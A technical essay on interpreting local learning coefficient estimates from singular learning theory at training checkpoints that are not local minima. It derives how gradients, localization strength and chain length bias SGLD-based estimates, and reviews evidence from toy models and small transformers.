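# Interpreting learning coefficient estimates at training checkpoints that are not local minima

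## The learning coefficient and the assumption that checkpoints break

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures the degeneracy of a neural network at one setting of its parameters, meaning how much room there is to move the parameters near that setting while the network performs almost equally well. The idea comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed within Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameters give the same predictions. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) turned Watanabe's global quantity into a local one and showed how to estimate it by sampling. Researchers now run the estimator on checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at intervals during training, to follow the model's development. However, the definition holds only at a local minimum of the loss, and checkpoints of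 language models are rarely local minima.

### Loss, gradient and local minimum

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Its parameters, or weights, are the d numbers that determine those probabilities, written together as w. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens, so lower loss means better prediction. The population loss L(w) is this average over everything the data source could produce. It can't be computed exactly, so researchers use the empirical loss Lₙ(w), the same average over n samples.

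The gradient ∇L(w) is the vector of the loss's first derivatives. It points in the direction the loss rises fastest, and its length, or norm, gives the steepness. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. A parameter at which the gradient is zero is a critical point. A critical point is a local minimum if some ball around it contains no parameter with a lower loss. Otherwise it is a saddle, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, or more rarely a maximum.

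### The volume law

Let w₀ be a local minimum, and take a small ball around it in which no parameter has a lower loss. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in the ball for which L(w) − L(w₀) is less than ε. This volume shrinks with the tolerance, and Watanabe's theory gives the form of the shrinkage as ε goes to zero:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC, the whole number m is the multiplicity, and c is a constant. When m is 1, halving an already small tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, which is why Lau and colleagues describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the solution twice as accurately.

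Suppose first that the excess loss is quadratic, equal to the sum of aᵢwᵢ² over all d parameters, with w₀ at the origin and every aᵢ positive. The parameters within tolerance fill an ellipsoid that extends a distance √(ε/aᵢ) along direction i. Its volume is proportional to the product of these distances, so it equals ε^(d/2) times a factor that depends on the aᵢ. Hence λ = d/2, and the steepness of the loss affects only the constant c. Making the loss a thousand times steeper in every direction reduces the volume at each tolerance but does not change λ. For this reason Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, warn against picturing the LLC as the broadness of a basin.

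If one parameter has no effect on the loss, the low-loss region stretches across the whole ball in that direction at every tolerance, so the direction contributes 0 and λ falls to (d−1)/2. An unused direction can also involve several weights. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example (u+v)², where raising u and lowering v by the same amount changes nothing. The region within tolerance ε is a strip whose width shrinks like √ε, so λ is 1/2 although there are two parameters.

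Directions that the model uses only weakly fall between these cases. If the excess loss along a direction is w⁴, the condition w⁴ < ε holds on an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so the direction contributes 1/4 to λ. The function w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ therefore has λ = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. At the minimum, the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue for each quartic direction and each unused one, so counting its non-zero eigenvalues does not distinguish the two kinds.

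Contributions add up only when the loss is a sum of separate terms. For the product w₁²w₂⁴, the coefficient is 1/4. For w₁²w₂² on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, direct calculation gives V(ε) = 4√ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The low-loss region lies close to two crossing lines, and the crossing produces the logarithm.

Lau and colleagues also prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged. Such a change multiplies small volumes by factors that stay between two positive bounds, so it cannot alter the exponent that describes how volume scales. Curvature can change, because rescaling a weight rescales the second derivative.

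The volume-scaling definition of the learning coefficient fails at a checkpoint w₀ where the gradient is non-zero. The condition L(w) − L(w₀) < ε then includes everything downhill of w₀, which is roughly half of a small ball around it, however small ε becomes. The volume therefore tends to a positive constant and has no scaling exponent. Counting only parameters whose loss lies within ε of L(w₀) on either side does give an exponent, but it is 1 for every model at every such point. This is because a smooth change of coordinates makes the loss linear near w₀, so the region becomes a thin slab with volume proportional to ε. Volume scaling in the limit of small ε therefore cannot distinguish between checkpoints with non-zero gradients. If estimates at these checkpoints carry information, it must come from the loss at some finite distance from w₀, or from a different loss.

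### What the coefficient governs

In Bayesian learning the LLC has a precise job. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over parameters and, after n samples, multiplies the weight of each parameter by exp(−nLₙ(w)). The local free energy Fₙ of a neighborhood is minus the logarithm of the total weight inside it, so the neighborhood with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior probability. For a neighborhood of a local minimum w₀, Watanabe's free energy formula gives

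Fₙ = n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n + terms that stay bounded

The first term rewards fit and the second penalizes complexity. In a classical model with no degeneracy, λ is d/2, and the penalty reduces to the usual one based on parameter count. When two minima compete, the formula predicts that the posterior can switch from one to the other as the sample size n grows. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one and an LLC lower by 5. Ignoring lower-order terms, the simple solution holds most of the posterior as long as 5·log n exceeds 0.01·n, up to about 4,200 samples, and the complex one takes over beyond that. Hoogland and colleagues model the stages of neural network training on such transitions.

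That step is an analogy, since the LLC's role in a learner's preference for simple solutions has a rigorous basis only in the Bayesian case, as Lau and colleagues note. Even there, the formula requires w₀ to be a local minimum and at least as degenerate as any equally good point nearby. It also requires the likelihood to satisfy a technical condition on its variance, which they say may or may not be reasonable for real data.

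### The estimator

Measuring a volume directly in millions of dimensions is infeasible, so the estimator uses the losses of randomly drawn parameters instead. Suppose we draw parameters near w₀ with probability proportional to exp(−τL(w)) for some large τ. If the volume law holds with m = 1, the amount of parameter space with excess loss close to x is proportional to x^(λ−1). The excess losses of the draws then have density proportional to x^(λ−1)·exp(−τx), which is a gamma distribution with mean λ/τ, so multiplying the average excess loss by τ recovers λ.

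Lau and colleagues reach the same expression from the free energy formula, with the help of an approximation that Watanabe had devised for the free energy itself:

λ̂(w₀) = τ · ( E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w₀) )

The average E runs over the localized posterior, a distribution over parameters with density

p(w) ∝ exp( −τ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w₀‖² )

The Gaussian penalty replaces the hard edge of the ball, which would be awkward to enforce while sampling. With this substitution, the estimator provably recovers the leading terms of the free energy of the penalized distribution, but Lau and colleagues only conjecture that these terms contain the LLC, under conditions on γ that they leave to future work.

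The effective inverse temperature τ is the weight of the loss in the posterior, and equals n times an inverse temperature β. The loss at the draws is on average λ/τ higher than at w₀, so τ also sets the loss scale at which the estimator measures the landscape. Theory suggests β = 1/log n, which makes τ about 72,000 for a million samples. Hoogland and colleagues found that such a large τ requires very small steps and long chains, so they replaced n with the batch size. With their batches of 100, τ is about 22. If λ were 10 and the volume law held at both scales, the draws would average 0.00014 above the checkpoint's loss with the larger τ and 0.46 above it with the smaller, so the two settings would sample very different regions of the landscape.

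The localization strength γ sets how tightly the penalty holds the draws near w₀. If γ is too small, a sampling chain can escape from the area around w₀ to a region of lower loss. If it is too large, the penalty overwhelms the loss and the estimate becomes insensitive to the landscape. In a quadratic valley, a direction contributes close to its full 1/2 only if its curvature is large compared with γ/τ. Lau and colleagues recommend values from 1 to 10, based mainly on experience with simple linear networks, whereas Hoogland and colleagues used 300 for a one-layer language model.

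To draw from the localized posterior, both groups use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampler that resembles ordinary training with added noise. It starts at w₀ and repeats the update

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (h/2)·[ τ·∇ℓₜ(wₜ) + γ·(wₜ − w₀) ] + √h·ξₜ

where ℓₜ is the loss on a small random batch of data, h is the step size and ξₜ is fresh Gaussian noise with unit variance in every coordinate. The term with τ moves the parameters downhill, the term with γ pulls them back towards w₀, and the noise spreads them out. (An appendix of Hoogland and colleagues prints both of the bracketed terms with the opposite sign, evidently a slip, since that update would climb the loss and drift away from the checkpoint.) Averaging the batch losses along the chain, usually after discarding an initial stretch, and subtracting the loss at w₀ gives the estimate.

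There is good evidence that the procedure works where its assumptions hold. Deep linear networks, which multiply matrices with no nonlinearity between them, are the one realistic family of deep models with a known formula for the learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues randomly generated more than 500 of them, with up to 100 million parameters, and the estimates closely followed the theoretical values. The estimates remained accurate when they used a parameter found by training instead of the constructed minimum. These are clean problems, though, because a network of the same form generated the data. The estimates at trained parameters also came after 50,000 steps of plain gradient descent with momentum.

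Elsewhere, the absolute value of the estimate is less trustworthy. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that when only the sampler's settings were varied on a fixed trained model, the estimate changed log-linearly with γ, even though the LLC itself does not depend on any sampler setting. In *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023) ask only that the estimates rank models correctly, which is a weaker requirement than accuracy.

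### Why a checkpoint is rarely a minimum

λ̂ can be computed at any parameter, but the theorem that connects it to the LLC assumes that the parameter is a local minimum. Hoogland and colleagues apply the estimator throughout training while noting that their checkpoints will typically violate this assumption, and they find it surprising that the estimates are stable at all. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) limits the interpretation of the estimate as an approximate LLC to points near a local minimum. The clearest sign of a problem is a negative estimate, which occurs when the sampled parameters have lower loss than the checkpoint, because the LLC itself cannot be negative.

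Checkpoints of large models are normally not local minima because of how developers train them. At each step the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights, takes a mini-batch (a small random sample of text), computes the gradient of the loss on it and moves the weights a short distance downhill, scaled by a learning rate η. The usual optimizer is AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. For every weight it keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and it divides the first by the square root of the second, so each weight gets its own step size. It also multiplies every weight by 1 − ηζ at each step, a factor slightly below one. This shrinkage is called weight decay, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical value of ζ for language models. A learning-rate schedule changes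 η over the run, commonly with a short rise (warmup) followed by a long decline along half a cosine wave (annealing). Mini-batches, weight decay and the schedule each keep the weights away from a minimum of the population loss. Mini-batch noise keeps moving the weights as long as η is above zero. Weight decay pulls them towards the origin, so they can come to rest only where the loss gradient balances that pull, and there the gradient is not zero. The schedule ends the run when the compute budget runs out, whether or not the loss has stopped falling.

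Weight decay can keep a checkpoint from being a minimum of the original loss even after perfect convergence. Suppose a developer adds a penalty α‖w‖² to the loss and trains to an exact minimum of the sum. The gradient of the original loss at that point is −2αw, which is zero only if w is zero. Lau and colleagues created this mismatch in experiments on ResNet18, an image classifier, when they trained with the penalty and then sampled with the unpenalized loss. Loshchilov and Hutter showed that weight decay and a quadratic penalty are not equivalent for adaptive optimizers, so with AdamW one cannot assume that training ends at a minimum of the loss plus α‖w‖².

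Measurements confirm that gradients need not shrink during training. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) tracked the norm of the full-batch gradient, which excludes mini-batch noise. The norm fell for the language model BERT and for a small image task, as textbook theory predicts. It hardly fell for GPT-2, though the loss kept improving, and it rose on the larger ImageNet task. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) shows the gradient norm of a 120-million-parameter language model more than doubling towards the end of its run. He attributes the rise to an interaction between weight decay, the learning rate schedule and normalization layers (layers that rescale a network's internal signals). The strength of the weight decay also matters. In *ScheduleFree+* (2026), a study of training without a conventional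 schedule, the norm more than doubled with a decay of 0.05 and stayed more stable with 0.002. A late checkpoint is thus not automatically closer to a critical point than an earlier one, and a researcher who wants to assume that it is closer has to measure the gradient.

There are four views of what the estimate means at such a point. The first is that the estimates are a guide to real structure in the model. The evidence for this is Hoogland and colleagues' finding that plateaus in the curve of estimates separate periods in which small transformers learn different things. The second, which the same researchers conjecture, is that the estimate is the LLC of some potential other than the population loss, one for which the current parameter is a critical point. The third, from Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*,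 is to change the loss so that it measures how far a perturbed model's outputs depart from the checkpoint's own, which makes every checkpoint a global minimum by construction. The fourth is that the estimate is a soft count of the directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold set by γ and τ, and Ji and colleagues give a formula for it.

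## What the estimator returns on a slope

The four views differ on what the estimate means, so we first derive its value. If the loss is quadratic near the checkpoint, the estimate has an exact formula that includes the gradient. Deriving the formula requires only the mean and variance of a Gaussian.

### One direction at a time

Take axes along the eigenvectors of the Hessian at w₀. Along one of them, let x be the displacement from the checkpoint, g the slope and h the curvature. (The sampler's step size, which the update rule above called h, is s from here on.) The loss along this direction is

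L(w₀ + x) = L(w₀) + g·x + ½·h·x²

and the localized posterior gives x a density proportional to exp(−τ·g·x − ½(τh + γ)·x²). If τh + γ is positive, this is a Gaussian with mean −τg/(τh + γ) and variance 1/(τh + γ). The average excess loss is g times the mean, plus h/2 times the sum of the variance and the squared mean. Multiplying by τ and collecting terms gives the contribution of this direction to λ̂:

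½ · τh/(τh + γ) − τ²g²(τh + 2γ) / (2(τh + γ)²)

The penalty has the same strength in every direction, so the directions are independent and λ̂ is the sum of their contributions.

The first part is the curvature term, which comes from the sampler's random spread up the sides of a valley. The second part, with the minus sign, is the slope term. It arises because the draws center on a point τg/(τh + γ) downhill from the checkpoint, where the loss is lower. Whenever the Gaussian exists, τh + 2γ is positive, so a gradient can only lower the estimate.

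*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) derives the same decomposition in matrix form. Ji and colleagues give the case h = 1 in an appendix to show how a center away from the minimum can produce a negative statistic. When g = 0, only the curvature term remains, and it agrees with their formula for a quadratic loss at its minimum, where they write 1/√γ as a radius r.

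### Four limits

If localization is weak and the direction curves upwards, the contribution tends to

½ − τ · g²/(2h)

The fraction g²/(2h) is the height of the checkpoint above the bottom of the quadratic valley, which is how much the loss can still fall in that direction. The sampler moves to the bottom and explores there, but the estimator subtracts the loss at the checkpoint, where the sampler started. The estimate is therefore ½, the value it would have at the bottom, minus a term that reflects unfinished training. When τ is 21.7, the value Hoogland and colleagues used for their language models, each 0.1 by which the loss can still fall lowers the estimate by 2.17.

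In a direction where h is zero but g is not, the curvature term vanishes and the contribution is −τ²g²/γ. The loss has no minimum along that direction, so only the penalty limits how far the samples move downhill. As γ goes to zero, the contribution goes to minus infinity.

When the curvature h is negative, an equilibrium exists only if the penalty outweighs it, which requires γ > τ|h|. For τ = 21.7 and γ = 100, that allows downward curvature of up to 4.6. Beyond this the quadratic loss falls faster than the penalty rises and the chain diverges, though Cai points out that the true loss may level off and still allow an equilibrium. Where the equilibrium exists, both terms are negative. With h = −1 and no slope, the contribution at these settings is −0.14, compared with +0.09 for h = +1. A saddle can therefore have a negative estimate even though it is a critical point.

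The last limit is very tight localization, with γ much larger than τ|h| in every direction. Here the sum over directions simplifies to

λ̂ ≈ (τ/γ) · ( ½·tr H − τ·‖g‖² )

where tr H, the Hessian trace, is the sum of all the curvatures and ‖g‖ is the norm of the full gradient. Cai obtains this expansion as well. In this regime, doubling γ halves the estimate and leaves its sign alone.

### When the estimate turns negative

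For a direction with positive curvature, the contribution is negative when

g² > (h/τ) · (τh + γ)/(τh + 2γ)

The last factor falls from 1 to ½ as γ grows, so stronger localization, perhaps surprisingly, makes it easier for a slope to turn the contribution negative. Hoogland and colleagues give γ = 100 for their two-layer language model, although a table in the same appendix lists 200. The values below use τ = 21.7 and h = 1.

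| Slope g | Contribution with γ near 0 | Contribution with γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.089 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.054 |
| 0.2 | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| 0.3 | −0.48 | −0.23 |

At a slope of 0.3, localization cuts the slope term from 0.98 to 0.32, but it also cuts the curvature term from 0.50 to 0.089, and the estimate stays below zero. At a slope of 0.2, localization changes the estimate from positive to negative.

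Lau and colleagues list a larger γ among the remedies for negative estimates. If the slope lies along a single curved direction, a larger γ shrinks the negative estimate but never makes it positive. It can make the estimate positive when the slope and the curvature lie in different directions. Suppose one direction is flat with a slope of 0.1 and another has curvature 1 and no slope. Together they contribute −4.23 with γ = 1 and +0.04 with γ = 100, even though the checkpoint is no closer to a minimum.

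In a large model, the slope's effect can also be too small to notice in the total. Suppose the model has 1,000 directions with curvature 1 and no slope, in addition to the direction with g = 0.3. At γ = 100, each of the 1,000 contributes 0.089, so together they contribute about 89, and the −0.23 from the sloped direction barely changes the total. The total would turn negative only if the gradient norm exceeded about 5. A positive estimate in a large model is therefore not evidence that the checkpoint is at or near a minimum.

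A change in the estimate is ambiguous for the same reason. With those 1,000 directions, the estimate rises from about 57 to about 86 when the gradient norm falls from 3 to 1, even though the curvature has not changed in any direction.

A negative estimate is more informative. Sampling error aside, it shows that the sampler reached points with lower loss than the checkpoint. In *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, a study of networks trained to satisfy a differential equation, Barajas-Solano (2026) infers from a negative value that the checkpoint is not a minimum. That inference is a little too strong, since Lau and colleagues note that a chain can also leave the neighborhood of a true local minimum.

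When localization is tight, the slope term has one more factor of τ than the curvature term, so a larger τ makes the estimate more sensitive to slope. At τ = 21.7 and weak localization, the contribution from a direction of curvature 1 turns negative at a slope of 0.21. At the theoretical value of about 72,000, a slope of 0.004 is enough. Hoogland and colleagues chose the smaller τ for practical reasons, but in the quadratic model it also makes their estimates less sensitive to slope.

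### Changing the baseline or the statistic

Part of the trouble is the loss that the estimator subtracts. If one could subtract the loss at the valley floor instead of the loss at the checkpoint, the contribution of an upward-curving direction would be

½ · τh/(τh + γ) + τγ²g² / (2h(τh + γ)²)

which is never negative. With g = 0.3 and γ = 100 it is 0.75, where the usual baseline gives −0.23. The slope has not gone away. It now raises the estimate, because the penalty holds the draws part of the way up the side of the valley.

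In practice nobody knows the loss at the valley floor, and the estimate varies widely with the baseline used in its place. In Cai's small image classifiers after one epoch of training, the same chains gave estimates of about −3,160 with the checkpoint's loss as the baseline, 235 with the lowest loss along the chain, and 4,320 with a baseline taken from the final checkpoint.

Cai's preferred alternative, which builds on a result of Toru Imai, needs no baseline at all. It multiplies the variance of the loss across the draws by τ². At a minimum, and for large enough τ, this also converges to the learning coefficient. Adding a constant to the loss does not change its variance, so the unknown floor drops out. The slope does not, because a sampler that moves about on a slope meets higher and lower losses. For the quadratic model the variance statistic is

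½ · (τh/(τh + γ))² + τ²γ²g² / (τh + γ)³

In a flat direction, the variance statistic equals +τ²g²/γ, the negative of what the usual estimator returns. In the running example, with h = 1, g = 0.3 and γ = 100, it is +0.25. The statistic therefore never turns negative on a slope, so a reader has even less warning of the slope than with the usual estimator.

### Chains too short to reach equilibrium

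These formulas describe draws from the localized posterior, which a chain produces only after its starting point has stopped affecting its position. In a direction of curvature h, the distance between the chain's average position and the equilibrium position shrinks by a factor of about e every 2/(s(τh + γ)) steps, and the spread settles twice as fast. For the two-layer model of Hoogland and colleagues, with s = 0.001 and γ = 100, this time is at most 20 steps wherever the curvature is not negative. The chains ran for 200 steps, so in the quadratic model they had time to settle.

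Other published settings are very different. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) used τ = 30, γ = 0.01 and a step size of 0.00005, with 4,000 steps per chain and the first 2,500 discarded. Those 2,500 steps cover at least one settling time only in directions with curvature above roughly 0.5. A flat direction would need about 4 million steps. The penalty alone would let each coordinate spread to a standard deviation of 10, but random steps of this size take it only to about 0.45 by the end of the chain. In flat directions, the chain therefore stays near its starting point because it is short, and the nominal γ has almost no effect.

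The estimate from an unsettled chain has its own simple approximation. After k steps the position has drifted by −½·s·k·τ·g, and the variance of each coordinate has grown to s·k. The drift lowers the loss by ½·s·k·τ·‖g‖², while the diffusion raises it by ½·s·k·tr H. The estimate from the draw at step k is therefore about

½ · τ · s · k · ( tr H − τ·‖g‖² )

and averaging over the whole chain up to that step halves it. The approximation holds while s·k·(τ|h| + γ) is much less than 1 in every direction. Ji and colleagues derive an exact expression for a chain of any length on a quadratic loss without a slope, and for a short chain it reduces to the trace part of this formula.

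The formula implies that the estimate is positive if the Hessian trace exceeds τ‖g‖², which is half as strict as the condition for tight localization at equilibrium. A chain under a tight penalty can therefore give a positive estimate early on and a negative one once it settles. The formula also implies that a short chain returns an ordinary-looking finite number even in directions of negative curvature where no equilibrium exists. The estimate grows in proportion to s·k, so comparing its size between two studies makes little sense unless their step sizes and chain lengths match.

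Lau and colleagues warn that too few steps lead to an underestimate. That is right at a minimum, where a longer chain reaches higher loss, but on a slope too few steps can lead to an overestimate. With the settings of Carroll and colleagues, a flat direction of slope g would contribute −90,000·g² at equilibrium, but the draws they kept would give only about −73·g² because the chain is short.

Lau and colleagues recommend extending the chain until the loss stops rising, and they caution that even a slow upward trend can mean a serious underestimate. In a large sweep by Ji and colleagues, the loss was still rising during the final draws in about 90 percent of cases. In the short-chain formula, a rising loss means that diffusion is outpacing drift, which can happen even when the gradient is not zero.

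Large steps also cause an error. On a quadratic loss, a finite step size multiplies the curvature term by 1/(1 − s(τh + γ)/4) and leaves the slope term unchanged. In a one-parameter example, Cai calculates an estimate of 0.526 instead of 0.500. At the settings of Hoogland and colleagues, the error increases the curvature term by about 3 percent for a curvature of 1 and more than doubles it for a curvature of 100. Above a curvature of about 180, the chain has no equilibrium. High-curvature directions therefore limit the step size, while low-curvature directions need large steps or very long chains. Samplers that adapt the step to each parameter ease this conflict, and *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark of samplers, found that they estimated the LLC of deep linear networks better.

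### Where the quadratic model fails

A quadratic approximation is accurate only near the point where it is made, and the draws may not stay close to that point. In the example with 1,000 directions, an estimate of 89 at τ = 21.7 means that the sampled networks' loss is on average 4.1 higher than the checkpoint's. For a language model that is a severe loss of ability, and the derivatives at the checkpoint don't predict the loss well that far away. Small displacements in many parameters can also add up to a large distance. With γ = 100, a coordinate that the loss barely constrains has a standard deviation of 0.1. In a model of 3 million parameters, roughly the size of the language model Hoogland and colleagues studied, displacements of that size in every coordinate would put a draw at a distance of about 170 from the checkpoint.

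The quadratic formula fails most clearly on quartic directions. If the loss along a direction is x⁴, both g and h are zero at the origin, so the formula gives a contribution of 0, while the correct value with weak localization is ¼. Adding a slope makes the error larger. For a loss of 0.3x + x⁴, h is still zero, and the formula gives −42 at τ = 21.7 and γ = 1. But the quartic term keeps the loss from falling more than 0.095 below its value at the origin, so the true contribution cannot be below −2.1.

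The same reasoning gives a bound that doesn't assume a quadratic loss. The average loss of the draws cannot be below the lowest loss in the landscape, which is at least zero for a language model. Apart from sampling noise, λ̂ is therefore at least −τ·L(w₀). For a checkpoint with a loss of 3 and τ = 21.7, λ̂ cannot fall below about −65, whatever the quadratic formula predicts for flat or downward-curving directions.

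Escapes are a separate failure. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) ran SGLD from known critical points of a very small network. At the critical points with higher loss, a badly chosen step size could make the chain escape to a different configuration with lower loss. The gradient at the starting point was zero, so the slope term did not cause these escapes. Smaller steps reduced the problem but required longer chains. Hoogland and colleagues advise using the smallest γ that still prevents escapes.

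A slope and an escape both lower the average loss over a chain, so the final estimate alone cannot distinguish them, but the loss recorded along the chain can help. On a slope, the loss falls from the first step, then levels off as the penalty restrains the chain or the chain reaches the valley floor. In an escape, the loss usually hovers around a steady level before dropping suddenly.

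## The view that the estimates track real structure

Two kinds of evidence support running the estimator on every checkpoint. The estimates come close to the true learning coefficient at minima where researchers can calculate it. During training, the estimates also tend to level off or change direction at about the time a model's behavior or internal structure changes.

### Tests with a known answer

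Lau and colleagues checked their estimates on deep linear networks against a formula derived by Miki Aoyagi. Such a network has many equally good settings of its weights, since doubling one matrix and halving the next leaves the product unchanged. Some of these settings are more degenerate than others. *From Global to Local* points out that the formula gives the smallest coefficient at any optimal setting, so it is only a lower bound on the coefficient at the weights that Lau and colleagues generated.

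The benchmark fixes this by constructing weights whose exact coefficient is known. "Special" weights are optimal settings with the smallest possible coefficient, in networks of up to about 100 million parameters. "Generic" weights are arbitrary optimal settings, whose coefficients take much more computation to find, so these networks are limited to about 10,000 parameters. All five samplers started from these points seemed able to reach an average error of zero at some step size. With SGLD, however, the step sizes that gave the right average also made a significant fraction of the estimates diverge. Samplers that adapt the step to each parameter were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked pairs of networks correctly more often.

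SGLD's estimates were accurate when it started at generic weights but consistently too low when it started at special ones. Since special weights have lower coefficients, this bias exaggerates the difference between more and less degenerate points. If the same bias occurs in transformers, a curve of SGLD estimates will make a fall in the coefficient look steeper than it is.

Even at an exact minimum, SGLD's accuracy has been shown empirically but not proved. The usual convergence proofs assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance, or make a similarly strong assumption. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, which violates this assumption when N is two or more.

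Neither study tests a point far from a minimum. The closest cases are the trained networks in Lau and colleagues' experiments, which were near a minimum but not exactly at one. The same kind of test is impossible on a slope, because a point there has no LLC to compare the estimate with. Cai also has no known value for the deep networks tracked during training, unlike the functions u² and u²v² used in the controlled tests, which both have a coefficient of 1/2. For attention heads in a four-layer language model, the benchmark could measure only how stable and consistent the samplers' estimates were. With too large a step, SGLD could give plausible but inaccurate estimates there without any obvious warning.

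Lau and colleagues can't calibrate their estimates for the image classifier ResNet18, so they compare models that differ in only one respect. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger momentum each went with lower estimates and higher test accuracy. The training loss had reached zero in most of these runs, so it could not distinguish them. This is good evidence that the estimate contains information missing from the training loss, although it comes from late in training, where the assumption that the model is at a local minimum is least doubtful.

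### A toy model that trains in jumps

The first detailed evidence about estimates along a training run came in 2023 from *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. The model compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is a matrix with two rows and six columns, b is a vector of six biases, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Only one input is non-zero at a time. Each column of W is an arrow in the plane, and Chen and colleagues showed that the loss has critical points at which four, five or six of the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. For three of these critical points, they could compare the estimate with a theoretical coefficient.

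| Critical point | Loss | Theoretical LLC | Estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) |
| Pentagon with one positive bias | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) |

The estimates are all somewhat high, but they put the plain pentagon below the other two, as the theory does.

When Chen and colleagues trained the model by stochastic gradient descent, the loss plateaued near one critical point and then dropped suddenly to the level of another. The estimate jumped upwards at each drop, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". Across 400 training runs from varied starting points, the plateaus in the loss matched the critical points they had classified, and lower plateaus had higher estimates.

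Hoogland and colleagues cite this study as a sign that estimation away from minima gives sensible results. The study does go beyond the definition of the LLC, because a critical point need not be a minimum. But the toy model spends most of its training on plateaus, close to critical points, where the gradient is small. Only the few checkpoints taken during a drop in loss resemble a language model that is improving steadily.

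The toy model also produced negative estimates at the most degenerate critical points, although the ranking of the estimates was still correct. Chen and colleagues used the same sampler settings for every checkpoint, with γ = 1 and 500 steps, because they couldn't predict which critical points a run would visit. The loss along the chains showed that escapes caused the negative estimates.

To get usable values at the known critical points, the researchers chose the step size by hand for each group of points, from 0.0000005 to 0.00005, and ran ten chains of 10,000 steps at each point. They discarded any chain in which more than 5 percent of the draws had a lower loss than the critical point. None of the resulting averages was negative.

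Discarding chains that spend much of their time at lower loss is reasonable where the starting point is known to be critical, since such a chain has probably escaped. Applying this rule to an ordinary checkpoint would be a mistake. On a slope, the localized posterior is supposed to favor points of lower loss, so the rule would discard the chains that sample it correctly and keep the unrepresentative ones.

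### Stages in two transformers

Hoogland and colleagues provide the main evidence from larger models. Their first model is a language model with about 3 million parameters. It consists of two layers of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They trained it on part of the Pile, a public text collection. Their second model, with about 50,000 parameters, does linear regression. It receives a series of examples (x, y) generated by a hidden linear rule plus noise, and predicts y for each new x. The rule changes from one series to the next, so the model has to infer it from the examples, which is called in-context learning.

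For each checkpoint of the language model, they ran 20 chains with the settings given earlier. It is unclear whether γ was 100 or 200, but the choice affects the height of the curve much more than the position of its plateaus. For the regression model, they ran 10 chains of 5,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000 steps of each. Those settings imply a γ of about 67, at which a chain settles in about 100 steps even along a flat direction.

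Every checkpoint received the same sequence of batches and the same random noise. Hoogland and colleagues found that this smooths the curve without changing its overall shape. However, neighboring checkpoints then tend to share the same sampling error, so a smooth curve does not show that the estimates are precise.

To divide training into stages, they fitted a smooth curve to the estimates and calculated its slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step. They placed stage boundaries where this slope was zero, or where it came closest to zero and fell below a chosen tolerance. They then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

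| Stage | Training steps | Main changes found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Language model predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It starts to use token positions and learns common short sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop; the estimate falls |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads develop and in-context learning appears |
| LM5 | After 17,000 | None found |
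| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Regression model learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | It learns to infer the rule from the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | It gets worse on unusually large inputs and many normalization weights go to zero; the estimate falls |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same changes continue and spread to earlier layers; the estimate falls further |
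| LR5 | After 320,000 | None found |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token after that occurrence will come next. It relies on a head in the first layer that attends to the previous token. Other researchers had already described the circuit that these two kinds of head form, so Hoogland and colleagues knew what to measure.

Some of the matches are close. Removing the language model's information about token positions barely affected its loss until the boundary between LM1 and LM2, then affected it increasingly. The model's predictions were closest to the frequencies of two-token sequences around the same boundary. Other matches are looser. Attention to the previous token rose through both LM3 and LM4, and the heads of the future circuit began to interact during LM2, before their attention patterns changed.

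The boundaries also provide information that the loss curve does not. The first two boundaries in the regression model are clearly visible in the loss, but those in the language model are not. The trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which are simple measures of curvature, missed three of the four boundaries in the regression model.

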